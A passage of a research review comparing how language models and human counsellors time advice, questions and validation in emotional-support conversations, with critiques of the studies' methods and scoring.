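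In Hill's terms, these first replies combine comfort with material from the insight and action stages but mostly skip exploration. Hill's students learn to explore before they learn to interpret, whereas two-thirds of these replies interpreted the user's feelings after one message. In about a third of the replies, the model also named an emotion the user hadn't mentioned. Notsu and colleagues describe this as supplying emotional meaning instead of helping people find it for themselves.

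The three models were similar in how often they validated, interpreted and made emotion-focused suggestions, but very different in how often they explored. Claude Opus 4.7 explored in about two-thirds of its replies, GPT-5.5 in roughly a third and Gemini 2.5 Pro in fewer than a tenth. The criticism that models give advice too soon therefore fits Gemini 2.5 Pro much better than Claude Opus 4.7. But since Claude Opus 4.7 made suggestions about as often as the others, many of its replies must have contained both a question and advice that couldn't take account of the answer.

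Three features of the study may exaggerate the problem. First, its category of emotion-focused suggestions includes encouragement to be kinder to oneself or to see a situation differently, which is gentler than telling someone to apply for a benefit. Second, some of the messages asked for practical help, which motivational interviewing allows counsellors to give on request. The percentages combine these messages with ones that contained only venting. Third, messages written by a model tend to be coherent and complete, so they may leave less to ask about than a real person's first message. The study also had no human comparison group, so we don't know how many counsellors would have given advice in a single written reply.

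### Problem-solving over a whole conversation

A model that advises in its first reply might still explore afterwards. Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo (2026), in *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen*, followed conversations for up to ten turns from each side. GPT-4.1 played seven caregivers who had learned that day that a close relative had dementia. The caregivers had five personality profiles, because one pair differed only in gender and another only in age. Four models, including GPT-4.1, each supported all seven caregivers, for a total of 28 conversations. A fifth model, GPT-5.4, counted the instances of premature advice, which the researchers call premature problem-solving.

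Fonseca and colleagues give a reason for patience that doesn't depend on any school of counselling. Acute stress narrows attention and leaves less working memory for new information, so a person who has just had bad news can absorb little at once. Long replies full of plans therefore don't suit them, even when the plans are sensible. Fonseca and colleagues also measured reply length, including how many words the model wrote for each word from the caregiver.

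| Model | Premature problem-solving per conversation | Model's words per caregiver's word | Average words in a model's turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.71 | 1.79 | 276 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.71 | 1.88 | 354 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.00 | 1.84 | 313 |
| Mistral Medium | 4.29 | 3.26 | 587 |

All four models wrote far more than the caregivers did, but they differed more in how often they offered solutions too early. Over seven conversations per model, the reported averages amount to five instances each for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, seven for GPT-4.1 and thirty for Mistral Medium. Mistral Medium therefore produced almost two-thirds of the total, while DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each had at least two conversations with no instances. Three of the models averaged only about one instance per conversation, although Fonseca and colleagues describe premature problem-solving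 as a failing that all four share.

Mistral Medium's high count of premature advice probably reflects a lack of questions as much as early advice. Advice counts as premature only while the situation is unexplored, so a supporter who never asks questions can keep adding to the count. In five of Mistral Medium's seven conversations, the judge coded no turn as a question, although it gave each turn only one code and may have missed questions inside longer replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, asked roughly four questions for each reflection.

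Fonseca and colleagues also looked for "rushing past emotion", in which the supporter moves on from an emotional disclosure without acknowledging it. The judge found none in the 28 conversations. The first replies that Notsu and colleagues studied also had a high rate of validation. The more precise criticism is therefore that newer models typically comfort the seeker and then advise her in the same message. Such a model would acknowledge the fear of the woman who lost her job, but it would advise her before she could say that her husband doesn't know.

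The results come from only seven caregivers, all in the same situation, with one conversation for each pairing of caregiver and model. GPT-5.4 alone judged the models' conduct, and no human coder checked its counts. It comes from the same company as GPT-4.1, though it did not favour that model in the overall ranking. The definition of premature problem-solving makes no exception for caregivers who ask what to do, as someone might well do on the day of a diagnosis.

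The lack of a human comparison group matters most for the word ratios. A ratio above one seems high for a listener, but counsellors who type their replies might exceed it too. In Scholich and colleagues' study, therapists wrote only about a quarter as much as chatbots in reply to the same messages, which partly answers the question. No similar figure exists for premature problem-solving, so it is unclear whether trained volunteers would do it less often than once in ten turns.

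### Advice after a crisis

All of these studies look at a single conversation, but many people talk to the same assistant for months. For them, advice can come too early in a recovery as well as in a chat. Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering Is Not Enough*, studied this with simulated users based on the donated chat histories of 22 people. They created 1,584 versions by varying each user's tone and knowledge of health. Each version went through 60 sessions with an assistant that could remember earlier sessions. In most runs, a crisis involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or severe anxiety occurred halfway through.

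The researchers worked with three mental health professionals to define four states of recovery, from acute crisis to rebuilding a routine. They also sorted advice by purpose: calming the person now, connecting them with continuing support, or encouraging long-term care. They treat advice as premature if it suits a later state than the user has reached and the user hasn't invited it. For example, a user who says a breathing exercise has helped her feel calmer is still settling. Suggesting that she start regular therapy would be premature unless she had asked about it, even if the assistant already knew a lot about her life. In the other studies, by contrast, whether advice is premature depends on how much the supporter has learned.

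Min and colleagues compared sessions about the crisis with calm stretches of the same conversations, matched by type of topic, position and state of recovery. In the crisis sessions, 7.4% of the assistant's advice was premature, against 2.3% in the calm stretches, and the rate was higher for all 22 users. A greater amount of advice can't explain the difference, because the rate is a share of the advice given and the assistant gave advice less often in the crisis sessions (68.3% of turns against 74.4%). The premature rate is therefore better evidence about timing than the first-use turns in Chiu and colleagues' study.

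The assistant was most likely to move on to plans too soon with users who had stopped making progress. When users returned to the crisis in obvious distress and then withdrew from the conversation, 18.4% of the advice was premature, compared with 10.1% when users reflected on the crisis and asked for a next step. A counsellor would probably slow down with someone who withdraws.

The assistant also sometimes made the opposite mistake and gave advice that lagged behind the user's recovery, such as another calming exercise for someone who was ready for longer-term help. Among users who had reached the later states of recovery after an anxiety crisis and didn't mention the crisis again, 41.6% of the advice lagged in this way. The assistant did give less advice to users who wrote in an upset tone, and a slightly smaller share of that advice was premature.

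These figures describe one assistant model, Gemma 4-31B, talking to users played by a smaller model. The scoring is also strict about readiness, because a user moves to the next state only after two separate messages that show progress. Advice given at the first sign of progress counts as premature unless the user invited it, although some counsellors would consider responding to that first sign good listening.

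Min and colleagues also found that, among users who didn't return to the crisis, most of the relevant sessions lacked support that the clinicians expected: 82.7% after an anxiety crisis, 61.4% after self-harm and 59.3% after suicidal thoughts. Most often, the assistant didn't follow up or didn't suggest or work out a plan for the next steps. An assistant can therefore recommend therapy to someone who has only just calmed down, and still never help her arrange it once she is ready.

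## The view that models do not move the conversation forward

On this view, models stay with one strategy for too long, whether it is asking questions, comforting or advising. A supporter can therefore avoid early advice and still not help the seeker make progress. Suppose the woman who lost her job has explained that her husband doesn't know, that she pretends to go to work, and that she is frightened about the rent. A sixth question about her mornings would make her describe the same problem again. A third budgeting tip or a fourth assurance that her fear is understandable wouldn't help her either.

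The two main studies disagree about which strategy models favour. Baldo and colleagues tested models from 2026 and found that they ask far more questions than therapists do. Zhan and colleagues studied older models and found that they gave a great deal of advice and asked too few questions.

### Three recent models in the therapist's place

Baldo and colleagues based their ten strategies on an existing inventory of 60 things that therapists of different schools do. The ten are asking questions, reflecting or validating (a single category), interpreting, challenging, explaining how something works, setting goals, planning a next step, teaching or practising a skill, strengthening the client's readiness for change, and checking how the conversation is going.

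The human transcripts come from recorded sessions of cognitive and behavioural therapy, which treats distress by examining thoughts and practising new behaviour. The collection includes both ordinary sessions and demonstrations for trainees, and the team's psychologists removed transcripts that illustrated the therapy poorly. The human baseline is therefore closer to textbook therapy than a sample of ordinary sessions would be.

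The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM 5.2 and GPT 5.6 Terra in two ways. In the human-anchored test, each model wrote four versions of each therapist turn from the real transcript up to that point, so its own questions never affected later turns. The model-led sessions used 40 fictional clients, all played by GPT-5.2. Another model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, labelled the turns, and its labels matched the psychologists' labels about as closely as the psychologists' labels matched one another. The table shows how many turns contained each strategy, averaged over the three models.

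| Strategy | Human therapists | Models, human-anchored | Models, model-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 27.4% | 64.4% | 46.0% |
| Reflection and validation | 56.6% | 18.2% | 44.8% |
| Teaching or practising a skill | 8.3% | 7.6% | 0.3% |
| Explaining how something works | 5.4% | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| Planning a next step | 4.3% | 4.9% | 6.7% |
| Interpretation | 3.4% | 1.6% | 14.3% |
| Average strategies per turn | 1.17 | 1.07 | 1.26 |

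In the human-anchored test, the models asked questions more than twice as often as the therapists and reflected or validated about a third as often. The therapists reflected about twice for every question, close to the ratio SAMHSA's manual recommends for motivational interviewing. The models asked three and a half questions for every reflection.

However, these figures don't show that the models explored for longer. Questions and reflection are both ways of exploring, and together the therapists used them 84.0 times per hundred turns and the models 82.6 times. The models explored differently, asking questions where the therapists would have reflected. This difference matters because a client who gets mostly questions has to supply new material in every turn and seldom hears what the supporter has understood.

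Part of the difference also comes from comparing speech with text. The coding manual counts "mm-hm" and "right" as showing understanding when they signal attention, and the classifier's instructions also count a lone "okay". Therapists say these words constantly while a client talks. A model that types its replies has little reason to send "okay" as a whole message, so it could hardly reach 56.6% even if it listened as well as a therapist.

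When the models led the sessions, they asked questions and reflected about equally often. GPT 5.6 Terra changed most, nearly halving its rate of questions and tripling its rate of reflection. The 64.4% figure is therefore a poor guide to how these models run their own sessions. The models also interpreted four times as often as the therapists, which in Hill's terms is a move from exploration to insight.

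The averages also hide differences between models. In the human-anchored test, GLM 5.2 exceeded the human rate of questions by about half as much as the other two models did, and it offered interpretations about as often as the therapists did. Across all strategies, its rates differed from the human rates by an average of 4.75 percentage points, compared with 9.26 for GPT 5.6 Terra and 9.49 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

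### Exercises that models continue but rarely start

The better evidence that models fail to move the conversation forward comes from their use of practical exercises, such as rehearsing a difficult conversation or trying slow breathing together. The therapists used 8.3% of their turns for these, or about four turns in a session of 48. The models' rate was close to this in the human-anchored test, at 7.6%, but fell to 0.3% in sessions they led, or about one turn in every seven sessions of that length.

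Baldo and colleagues attribute the drop to how exercises unfold. An exercise takes several turns, and every turn that continues it gets the label. Once a human therapist has proposed a role-play, the model plays its part, but it rarely proposes one itself. If each exercise lasted twelve turns, a model that never started one but continued every one in the transcript would match the therapist in eleven of the twelve turns, for a rate of 7.6%. The twelve-turn length is only an assumption, but the calculation shows how a human-anchored test can make a model look competent at exercises it would never start itself.

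Explanations fit the same pattern. In the human-anchored test, the models rarely explained anything. A therapist can explain in a single turn why avoiding something prolongs the fear of it, which leaves the model nothing to continue. The models explained more often in model-led sessions, mainly because of GPT 5.6 Terra, but still less than half as often as the therapists.

The models did reach the action stage, since they planned next steps at least as often as the therapists. They left out the practice that would prepare a client for those steps. A model might agree with the woman who lost her job that she will tell her husband on Sunday, but not help her rehearse what to say. How much this matters depends on the kind of help she wants. Practising skills is central to cognitive and behavioural therapy, but a friend or volunteer who listened well would not seem to have failed her by skipping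 it.

### How the strategies change during a session

Baldo and colleagues plotted how often each strategy appears against the percentage of the session completed. They discuss Claude Sonnet 4.6 in most detail and report similar trends for the other two models. Goal setting occurs mostly at the beginning, while planning becomes steadily more common towards the end. In the human-anchored test, most of the model's curves lie close to the therapists'. The clear exceptions are questions, which remain common throughout, and reflection and explanation, which the model uses too little.

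This match in timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model is given the real transcript, which shows how far the session has progressed. If the therapist has just begun to plan, the model can continue planning. In model-led sessions, which lack this cue, Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered interpretations about ten percentage points more often than the therapists did, and skill practice disappeared.

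Some of the paper's example transcripts suggest that a conversation can progress during a long run of questions. In one human session, the therapist plans a step 42% of the way through, then goes back to mainly asking questions for about 55 turns. These questions bring out the most important fact in the session, which is that the client has thoughts of suicide about once a month, typically at a weekend. The therapist starts planning for those weekends 86% of the way through.

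In the model-led examples, by contrast, GLM 5.2 planned five times between 53% and 69% of the way through one session, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 planned six times between 38% and 88% of the way through another. Baldo and colleagues call this an anxiety to take action. The researchers picked these sessions as illustrations, so they don't show how common the pattern is, but they fit poorly with the view that models only ask questions.

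Another example is meant to show excessive questioning. A client says her marriage has recently ended and she has felt very low and anxious since. The human therapist proposes to focus on the depression. Of 16 model replies at the same point, 14 consist only of a question, such as how long ago the divorce happened. But the client has only just said why she came. The therapists in Scholich and colleagues' study, who complained that chatbots gave a man advice despite having almost no information about him, would probably have welcomed a question there.

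### Instructions that favour questions

The instructions Baldo and colleagues gave the models may have caused much of the questioning. Each turn could have at most two sentences and had to do one thing: ask a question, reflect, or propose a focus. A single question without any preamble counted as a valid turn. When a topic came up, the model had to explore it in depth, one question or observation at a time, and it was told never to end the session.

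Other rules discouraged reflection. The models had to avoid echoing the client's phrases and sound like a real person, "not a therapist performing empathy". Many models reflect in the way these rules discouraged. Teaching a skill and explaining how something works were not among the three things a turn could do, and both are hard to fit into two sentences.

The limit of one thing per turn is close to human practice, since the therapists averaged 1.17 strategies per turn. But it forces the model to choose between asking and reflecting, and the rest of the instructions favour asking. By contrast, *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026) instructs the model not to ask for the sake of asking, and warns that ending every response with a question can seem mechanistic.

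The instructions can't explain everything, because GLM 5.2 received the same ones as the other models and stayed much closer to the therapists. The models also continued exercises under these rules, so the rules didn't rule out skill practice, although they gave a model little reason to start it. Separating the models' habits from the effect of the instructions would require a run with neutral wording, which the study doesn't include. The code and simulated sessions are planned for release, so other researchers could try this, at least for the model-led part.

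The simulated clients' instructions also slowed the sessions down. Clients had to send at least 40 messages, discuss at least four topics for ten or more exchanges each, and refuse to stop if the therapist tried to wrap up. Whenever the therapist suggested something, they had to raise doubts and ask what would happen if it didn't work. A model that planned the same step several times may just have been answering a client who kept questioning it.

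The therapists met their clients in person and could see when someone was close to tears or had lost interest, while the models had only text. All eight authors work for Sword Health, a digital health company, and they propose their own remedy, which gives the model the strategies as tools. They therefore have some interest in finding that ordinary models fall short. However, they state explicitly that they describe differences and make no claim about which conduct is better for clients.

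### Advice and information, turn after turn

Zhan and colleagues selected 322 emotional-support conversations that real people, rather than simulated clients, had with chatbots. Some came from WildChat, a large public archive of ChatGPT conversations. The others came from *SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025), a study in which employees of a technology company used an assigned chatbot for their own tasks and problems over about four weeks.

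The models repeated a strategy in the next turn nearly twice as often as human supporters did (a stickiness of 0.50 to 0.56, compared with 0.27). About three quarters of the pairs of neighbouring turns came from GPT-3.5-turbo, and the rest came from GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B-Chat. All three models are long out of date, so the result describes the chatbots of a few years ago. The models gave advice in 64% to 89% of their turns and information in 63% to 80%, but asked questions in only 25% to 34%, compared with 42% for the human supporters.

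The repetition was hard to detect from the text alone. Consecutive model replies shared more wording than consecutive human replies, but the two scored almost the same on a standard measure of similarity in meaning, 0.86 for the models and 0.87 for the humans. A model can recommend a walk in one turn and a phone call in the next, which gives the seeker advice twice even though the content is new.

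Using a strategy often is enough to raise its stickiness, so stickiness needs to be compared with how often the strategy follows a turn without it. For example, a model that gives advice in 80% of its turns, chosen at random, has a stickiness of 0.80, but it also gives advice after 80% of the turns that contain none, so the difference between the two rates is zero.

If the model still gives advice in 80% of its turns but repeats it 90% of the time, it can return to advice after only 40% of the turns without it. The difference between these two rates is now 0.50. In general, if a strategy appears in a steady share p of turns and is repeated in the next turn with probability s (its stickiness), the difference is (s − p)/(1 − p), which is also the correlation between one turn and the next. In Zhan and colleagues' data, this difference is small for human supporters and large for the models, so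 how often the models give advice can't by itself explain their higher scores.

However, the comparison doesn't rule out differences between conversations as an explanation. Imagine that half of the users want practical advice and get it in 90% of turns, while the other half want to vent and get it in 10%. Within each conversation, the model decides at random, at that rate, whether to give advice in each turn. If researchers pool all the turns, advice follows advice 82% of the time and follows its absence only 18% of the time, because most turns with advice come from the conversations where advice is common. The model seems to have a strong tendency to repeat itself, although it has only adapted to each user. The people who used the chatbots brought whatever problems they liked, whereas the human supporters worked on set topics, so this effect probably raised the models' scores more than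 the humans'.

The human supporters are also a weak standard. Zhan and colleagues describe their 50 comparison conversations as human–human, but Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) state in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* that no human was sharing a trouble in them. Paid online participants typed short messages, about 21 words on average, to a model that played a person in difficulty. When Zhan and colleagues had another model rate these messages for empathy, they averaged 2.90 out of 5. Replies from two small Qwen3 models told simply to be empathic averaged 3.60 and 3.75, even though the models varied their replies less than the human supporters did, with about twice the stickiness.

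Human supporters can also fail to move a conversation forward. In one of the example conversations, someone worn out by a promotion describes the pressure at work and the guilt at home. The supporter asks a question in each of the first five turns, but acknowledges how hard this must be in only one of them.

A model can also repeat itself by writing every reply to the same pattern, without being influenced by its last turn. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared 3,265 single replies from six models with 1,290 written by people. One template, an ordered sequence of strategies, matched 83% to 90% of the models' replies, and 60% to 83% of those in a separate sample. Human replies were more varied. Gueorguieva and colleagues think this template helps explain why people rate models' replies as more empathic than human ones.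 A pattern that works well once could become tiresome by the fifth turn, but single replies can't show whether it does.

### Repetition and willingness to return

Zhan and colleagues looked for signs that repetition bothers users. In 69 of the conversations from the technology company, users had rated their willingness to use the chatbot again from 1 to 5. They tended to be less willing when the chatbot repeated its strategies more. The rank correlation was −0.287, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Repetition accounts for about 8% of the variation in the ranks.

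If there were no relationship, about 1.7% of samples would show a correlation at least this large. But the researchers ran eight tests, pairing two measures of variety with four ratings, and only this one was statistically significant. A standard correction for eight tests would lower the threshold to about 0.6%, which this result does not meet. The other three correlations with stickiness, for success at the task, engagement and a positive interaction, were also negative, between −0.155 and −0.177. They add limited support, because a user who disliked a conversation would probably have marked it down on all four ratings.

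Other causes could explain the link between repetition and low ratings. Suh and colleagues asked each employee for at least five conversations, so the 69 conversations may include several from the same person. They also assigned people to four different chatbots, including a version of GPT-4 instructed to be more empathic, and a chatbot could be both more repetitive and worse in other ways. Across all 695 conversations, even a single poor reply substantially lowered a user's rating of the chatbot's empathy. If a user repeats a request because the first answer missed the point, the chatbot will probably repeat its strategy too, and the poor answer could explain both the repetition and the low rating.

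The survey also asked whether people would use the chatbot again for the same task, which does not measure whether it had helped them feel better. The correlation is a reason to run an experiment in which only the variety differs, but Zhan and colleagues treat it as stronger evidence and cite it in support of training models for variety.

### Validation without a next step

Comfort can become repetitive as well. *TherapyProbe* (Chandra, Navneet and Zhang, 2026) describes conversations in which a user expresses hopelessness, the chatbot validates the feeling, the user discloses something darker, and the chatbot validates that too. By the twelfth to fifteenth turn, the user sounds more hopeless than at the start. In one example, the user says that everyone would be better off without them, and the chatbot replies that feeling like a burden is painful. The reply is kind, but a counsellor would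 ask about suicide at that point.

The researchers found 67 distinct ways in which conversations with three small, older mental-health chatbots went wrong. The most common type, accounting for 19 of the 67, was repeated validation without any new perspective or way of coping. A search program steered the simulated client towards whatever produced failures, so these counts don't show how often this happens to real users. The program could also make the client escalate its distress, so validation may not have caused the client's growing hopelessness. Three practitioners who read a sample of transcripts found the pattern concerning and rated its severity at 3.8 out of 5.

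Chandra and colleagues recommend that developers count consecutive validations and require the model to offer a coping suggestion or a new perspective after a set number. This would end the loop, but it would not account for whether the user was ready, which counsellors are expected to judge in motivational interviewing. It could also replace one routine with another. In *Graph2Counsel* (2026), a project that uses models to write counselling dialogues, reviewers noted that even the preferred dialogues progressed predictably from check-in to problem, intervention and homework, and relied on the same few interventions when others would have fitted better.

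## The view that the test produces the mismatch

Some researchers suspect that their own tests create part of the gap between models and human supporters, and the results so far give them some reason to. Baldo and colleagues found that models mostly asked questions, Chiu and colleagues found that they gave too much advice, and earlier work found that they mostly reassured and rarely asked questions. These studies tested different models, but they also differed in what a model could do in one turn, who or what labelled its replies, and which answers counted as correct.

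### The next-strategy test

In the next-strategy test, researchers cut off a real conversation from ESConv and show the model everything before the cut. The model names the strategy that should come next and writes a message that uses it. It scores a point if it names the strategy that the human supporter used. If the woman who lost her job says that her husband doesn't know, and the human supporter responds by reflecting her feelings, a model that instead asks how long she can hide it from him gets no point.

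*Can Large Language Models be Good Emotional Supporter?* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested three models, now obsolete, on 4,833 such items. GPT-4 chose the same strategy as the human supporter 22.1% of the time, ChatGPT 20.5% and Llama 2-70B 17.5%. Choosing at random gave 12.6%. Answering "affirmation" every time would have given 17.9%, slightly more than Llama 2-70B. The table shows how often the human supporters and the models chose each strategy.

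| Strategy | Human supporters | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | Llama 2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 16.6% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 19.6% |
| Restatement | 7.4% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 8.0% |
| Reflection of feelings | 12.0% | 10.2% | 14.4% | 11.0% |
| Self-disclosure | 12.9% | 4.0% | 2.0% | 7.3% |
| Affirmation and reassurance | 17.9% | 60.0% | 64.0% | 32.0% |
| Suggestion | 16.1% | 20.7% | 7.6% | 11.2% |
| Information | 11.9% | 2.8% | 6.6% | 6.2% |
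| Other | 5.2% | 0.9% | 1.7% | 4.7% |

To measure these preferences, Kang and colleagues count each wrong answer as a win for the model's strategy over the human's. They fit a Bradley–Terry model, which gives every strategy i a strength p_i, so that i beats j with probability p_i/(p_i + p_j). The eight strengths average 1. GPT-4's strength was 4.26 for affirmation and 0.11 for questions. The formula therefore predicts that when GPT-4 and the human chose differently between these two, GPT-4 chose affirmation in 4.26/4.37, or 97%, of cases. Preference bias is the standard deviation of the eight strengths, which is 0 for a language model that favours no strategy. It was 1.38 for ChatGPT and 0.47 for Llama 2-70B, and is 1.35 for GPT-4 when calculated from its published strengths.

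Kang and colleagues then tried to reduce the bias. It rose to between 1.53 and 1.60 when ChatGPT revised its own answer, and to 1.56 when ChatGPT first reasoned about the seeker's state. Giving ChatGPT outside information lowered the bias, to 0.95 with inferences from a commonsense knowledge model and to 0.82 with four example conversations. With more than eight examples, the bias rose again because ChatGPT began to favour "other".

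The lowest bias, 0.36, came from a separate small model that the researchers had trained on ESConv to choose the strategy. Llama 2-70B also scored 0.36 with this planner, because the planner chose the strategy for both Llama and ChatGPT. The result shows that the trained planner has less bias than ChatGPT, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT's own preferences changed.

Kang and colleagues argue that preference bias makes a model perform poorly at particular stages. Most of their models did worst on items from the exploration stage, where they reassured people instead of asking about the problem. But human supporters' choices are hard to predict at any stage. Their most common choice was questions in the exploration items (24.8%), affirmation in the comforting items (24.1%) and suggestions in the action items (24.4%). A model that always recognized the stage and chose its most common strategy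 would still be marked wrong about three times in four, so a low score is weak evidence of poor judgement.

Matching the human's strategy also made little difference to how people rated the replies. On a five-point scale of how satisfied the seeker would be, ChatGPT's replies averaged 4.06 when it was assigned the human's strategy, 3.92 with a random one and 3.94 with none. In direct comparisons, raters preferred replies that followed the planner to ordinary ChatGPT replies by 61.1% to 25.0%, which fits the argument against bias. But they also preferred replies that ChatGPT had revised using its own feedback, by 50.5% to 24.5%, even though this revision had increased the bias.

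### Several strategies in one turn

A human supporter might write "That sounds lonely" and then, before the woman has replied, add "What would he say if he knew?" ESConv stores these as two utterances, each labelled with a strategy. Bai and colleagues found such combinations in 2,525 of 13,767 human responses and argue that the next-strategy test handles them badly. If the conversation is cut before the first utterance, the model has to choose one strategy where the human used two. If it is cut between them, the model has to continue a message the supporter has already begun, and its instructions don't explain this.

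*Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* (Zhu, Dou and colleagues, 2026) gives counts that show how much this could matter. It divides ESConv into 15,325 human turns, 17.7% of which combine strategies. These turns contain at least 18,366 uses of a strategy, and about one in six of those uses continues a turn already under way. If researchers made a test item from every use, about 31% of the items would come from combined turns. GPT-4 was wrong on 78% of Kang and colleagues' items. If those items had a similar mix, GPT-4 would have failed on about two-thirds of the items from single-strategy turns, even if it had failed on every item from a combined turn.

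The one-strategy rule can distort the results more by hiding the other strategies a model would use. Suppose a model would always reassure the seeker first and then ask a question. If it could name only one strategy, it would name affirmation every time and appear never to ask anything. Its preference bias would be extreme, even on items where the human used a single strategy. Baldo and colleagues' study allowed only one thing per turn, which could have favoured questions in the same way.

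Bai and colleagues therefore changed the task so that the conversation always ends with a message from the seeker and the model writes the supporter's whole reply, using one or more strategies. On this task, most of the five models they tested often used reflection, affirmation, questions and suggestions. DeepSeek-R1 asked questions and made suggestions more often than the human supporters did.

This is good evidence that the older test understated how much models ask and suggest, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the rule. Bai and colleagues compare their results with published ones instead of running the same models under both rules, and several of their models are newer. They also include two example conversations in the instructions, and examples alone had lowered ChatGPT's bias in the earlier study. They count how often each strategy appears without dividing by the total, so a model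 that uses more strategies per reply can exceed the human rate for several at once.

Zhu and colleagues trained three versions of the same small model, Llama-3.1-8B. One version used exactly one strategy per turn, and the other two could use more. Each version talked to a seeker played by GPT-5, which also judged whether the seeker's distress had eased enough within ten turns. The one-strategy version succeeded in 18 of 130 conversations, and the other two in 23 and 21. This small gain probably didn't come from combining strategies, because on the recorded conversations those two versions combined them in fewer than 3% of their replies. Further training in reasoning and strategy choice raised their success to 45 and 52 conversations, but the one-strategy version didn't receive that training.

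The one-strategy rule also can't explain findings from studies that didn't impose it. The chatbots that Scholich and colleagues tested could respond freely, but they made more than twice as many suggestions as the therapists and asked half as many questions.

### Scoring a sequence

Once a reply can contain several strategies, researchers need a way to compare two sequences of them. Bai and colleagues use the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other. They divide it by the length of the longer sequence and subtract the result from 1, so identical sequences score 1.

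Suppose the human supporter asked a question and then reflected, while the model reflected, asked a question and then made a suggestion. Inserting a reflection at the start of the human sequence and replacing the one at the end with a suggestion gives the model's sequence. That is two edits, and the longer sequence has three strategies, so the score is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. The table compares this reply with others the model could have given.

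| Model's reply | Edits | Longer sequence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question, reflection | 0 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Question, reflection, suggestion | 1 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Question | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Reflection, question, suggestion | 2 | 3 | 0.33 |
| Reflection, question | 2 | 2 | 0.00 |

The last two rows show an oddity in the score. A model that uses the human's two strategies in reverse order scores zero, the same as if it had used two unrelated ones, but adding a suggestion that the human didn't make raises its score to 0.33. The score also penalizes using more strategies than the human did. More than four-fifths of human turns contain one strategy, and a model that uses three can score at most 0.33 on those, even if one of its three is the human's. This helps explain why GPT-5, in Zhu and colleagues' test, matched the human sequence exactly in only 0.67% of replies and averaged 0.12 on the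 edit-distance score.

The score also depends a great deal on how finely someone labels the reply. In one of Bai and colleagues' examples, a man says that a machine trapped his hand at work. The human supporter's reply has a single label, reflection of feelings. GPT-4o's reply contains a remark that this sounds painful and traumatic, and a question about how he is coping. DeepSeek-R1's contains a remark that it sounds traumatic, an expression of sympathy, and a question about his recovery. The two replies are built almost alike, but GPT-4o labelled its own as reflection alone, while DeepSeek-R1 labelled its own as reflection, affirmation and question. GPT-4o therefore scores 1 and DeepSeek-R1 scores 0.33.

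The human labels in the same conversation have this problem too. In one message, the supporter describes their own car accident and ends by asking how the man was hurt, but the only label is self-disclosure. If this is common, the count of 2,525 understates how often human supporters combine strategies.

### The rating study

Bai and colleagues tested whether matching the human sequence matters by collecting six replies to each of 25 conversation histories: the human supporter's, one each from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and three from smaller models trained on ESConv. Six raters with a background in psychology scored all 150 replies from 1 to 7. The table gives the overall rating and, for the models, how often their strategies exactly matched the human's in the wider test.

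| Source of the reply | Exact match with human strategies | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.1% | 5.60 |
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 5.28 |
| Trained model, strategies predicted word by word | 2.2% | 4.44 |
| Human supporter | – | 4.42 |
| Trained model, whole sequence predicted at once | 11.2% | 4.12 |
| Trained model, each utterance planned in turn | 19.1% | 3.80 |

The trained model that best matched human strategies got the lowest rating, and the model that raters liked most rarely matched those strategies. Bai and colleagues conclude that several sequences can suit the same moment. This is probably true, but bad writing may explain more of the low rating. When a man described his trapped hand, the best-matching model asked whether he had been in an abusive relationship. It labelled the question a restatement, which was a reasonable strategy at that point, but the content was absurd.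 The overall ratings of the three trained models and the human supporters also didn't differ significantly.

Bai and colleagues write that both large models significantly outscored the human supporters on all five of their scales. Their results table supports this for DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4o's lead was significant for the overall rating, comforting and identifying the seeker's needs, but not for fluency or suggestions.

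The study is weaker evidence about timing, because the raters judged each reply in isolation and never saw whether the seeker could use the advice. One scale also measured whether the reply offered specific and feasible suggestions, so a supporter who was right to wait before giving advice would lose points on it. Several raters said they gave higher marks to replies that looked long and comprehensive, as the large models' replies often did. None of the raters was a trained counsellor, and the therapists in Scholich and colleagues' study objected to the chatbots' advice.

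### Order within one message

When a supporter asks a question, waits for the answer and then makes a suggestion, the answer can change the suggestion. A model that does both in one message can keep the same order, but it makes the suggestion before the seeker has answered. For example, it might ask the woman who lost her job whether she has anyone to talk to, and in the next sentence suggest going through the budget with her husband. A coder who reads strategies in sequence would see exploration followed by action, while one who records the turn in which each strategy first appears would enter 1 for both and see no order. Neither would record that the model made the suggestion without hearing her answer.

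Gueorguieva and colleagues examined this kind of order in single replies to posts on Reddit, an online forum, by looking for recurring sequences of tactics. The typical model reply begins with paraphrasing, validation or both, in any order, sometimes after an expression of sympathy. It then moves to advice, information and more paraphrasing, and may return to validation or encouragement before advising again. In the first of their two samples, the three models asked a question in only 1% to 11% of their replies. In the scheme that Liu and colleagues adapted from Hill, the typical reply is mostly comforting followed by action, with little exploration beyond paraphrasing.

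The full template, which fits most of the models' replies, matched 40% of replies by paid writers with a background in psychology and 6% of replies by Reddit users. However, the template has no place for self-disclosure, which appeared in 68% of the Reddit users' replies and in none of the models' replies in the first sample. A reply that begins with "I went through this last year" does not match, even if comfort and advice then follow in the usual order. The low match for Reddit users therefore partly reflects their use of self-disclosure. The template also allows any order within each run, so two replies that match it can still order their tactics differently.

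A forum post gives the model the whole story at once, with no prospect of a reply from the poster, which encourages the model to put everything into one message. Star, Aquilina and Lin (2026), in *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation*, tested what happens when the story arrives gradually. They cut 469 Reddit posts into fragments averaging 23 words and sent them one at a time to two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B.

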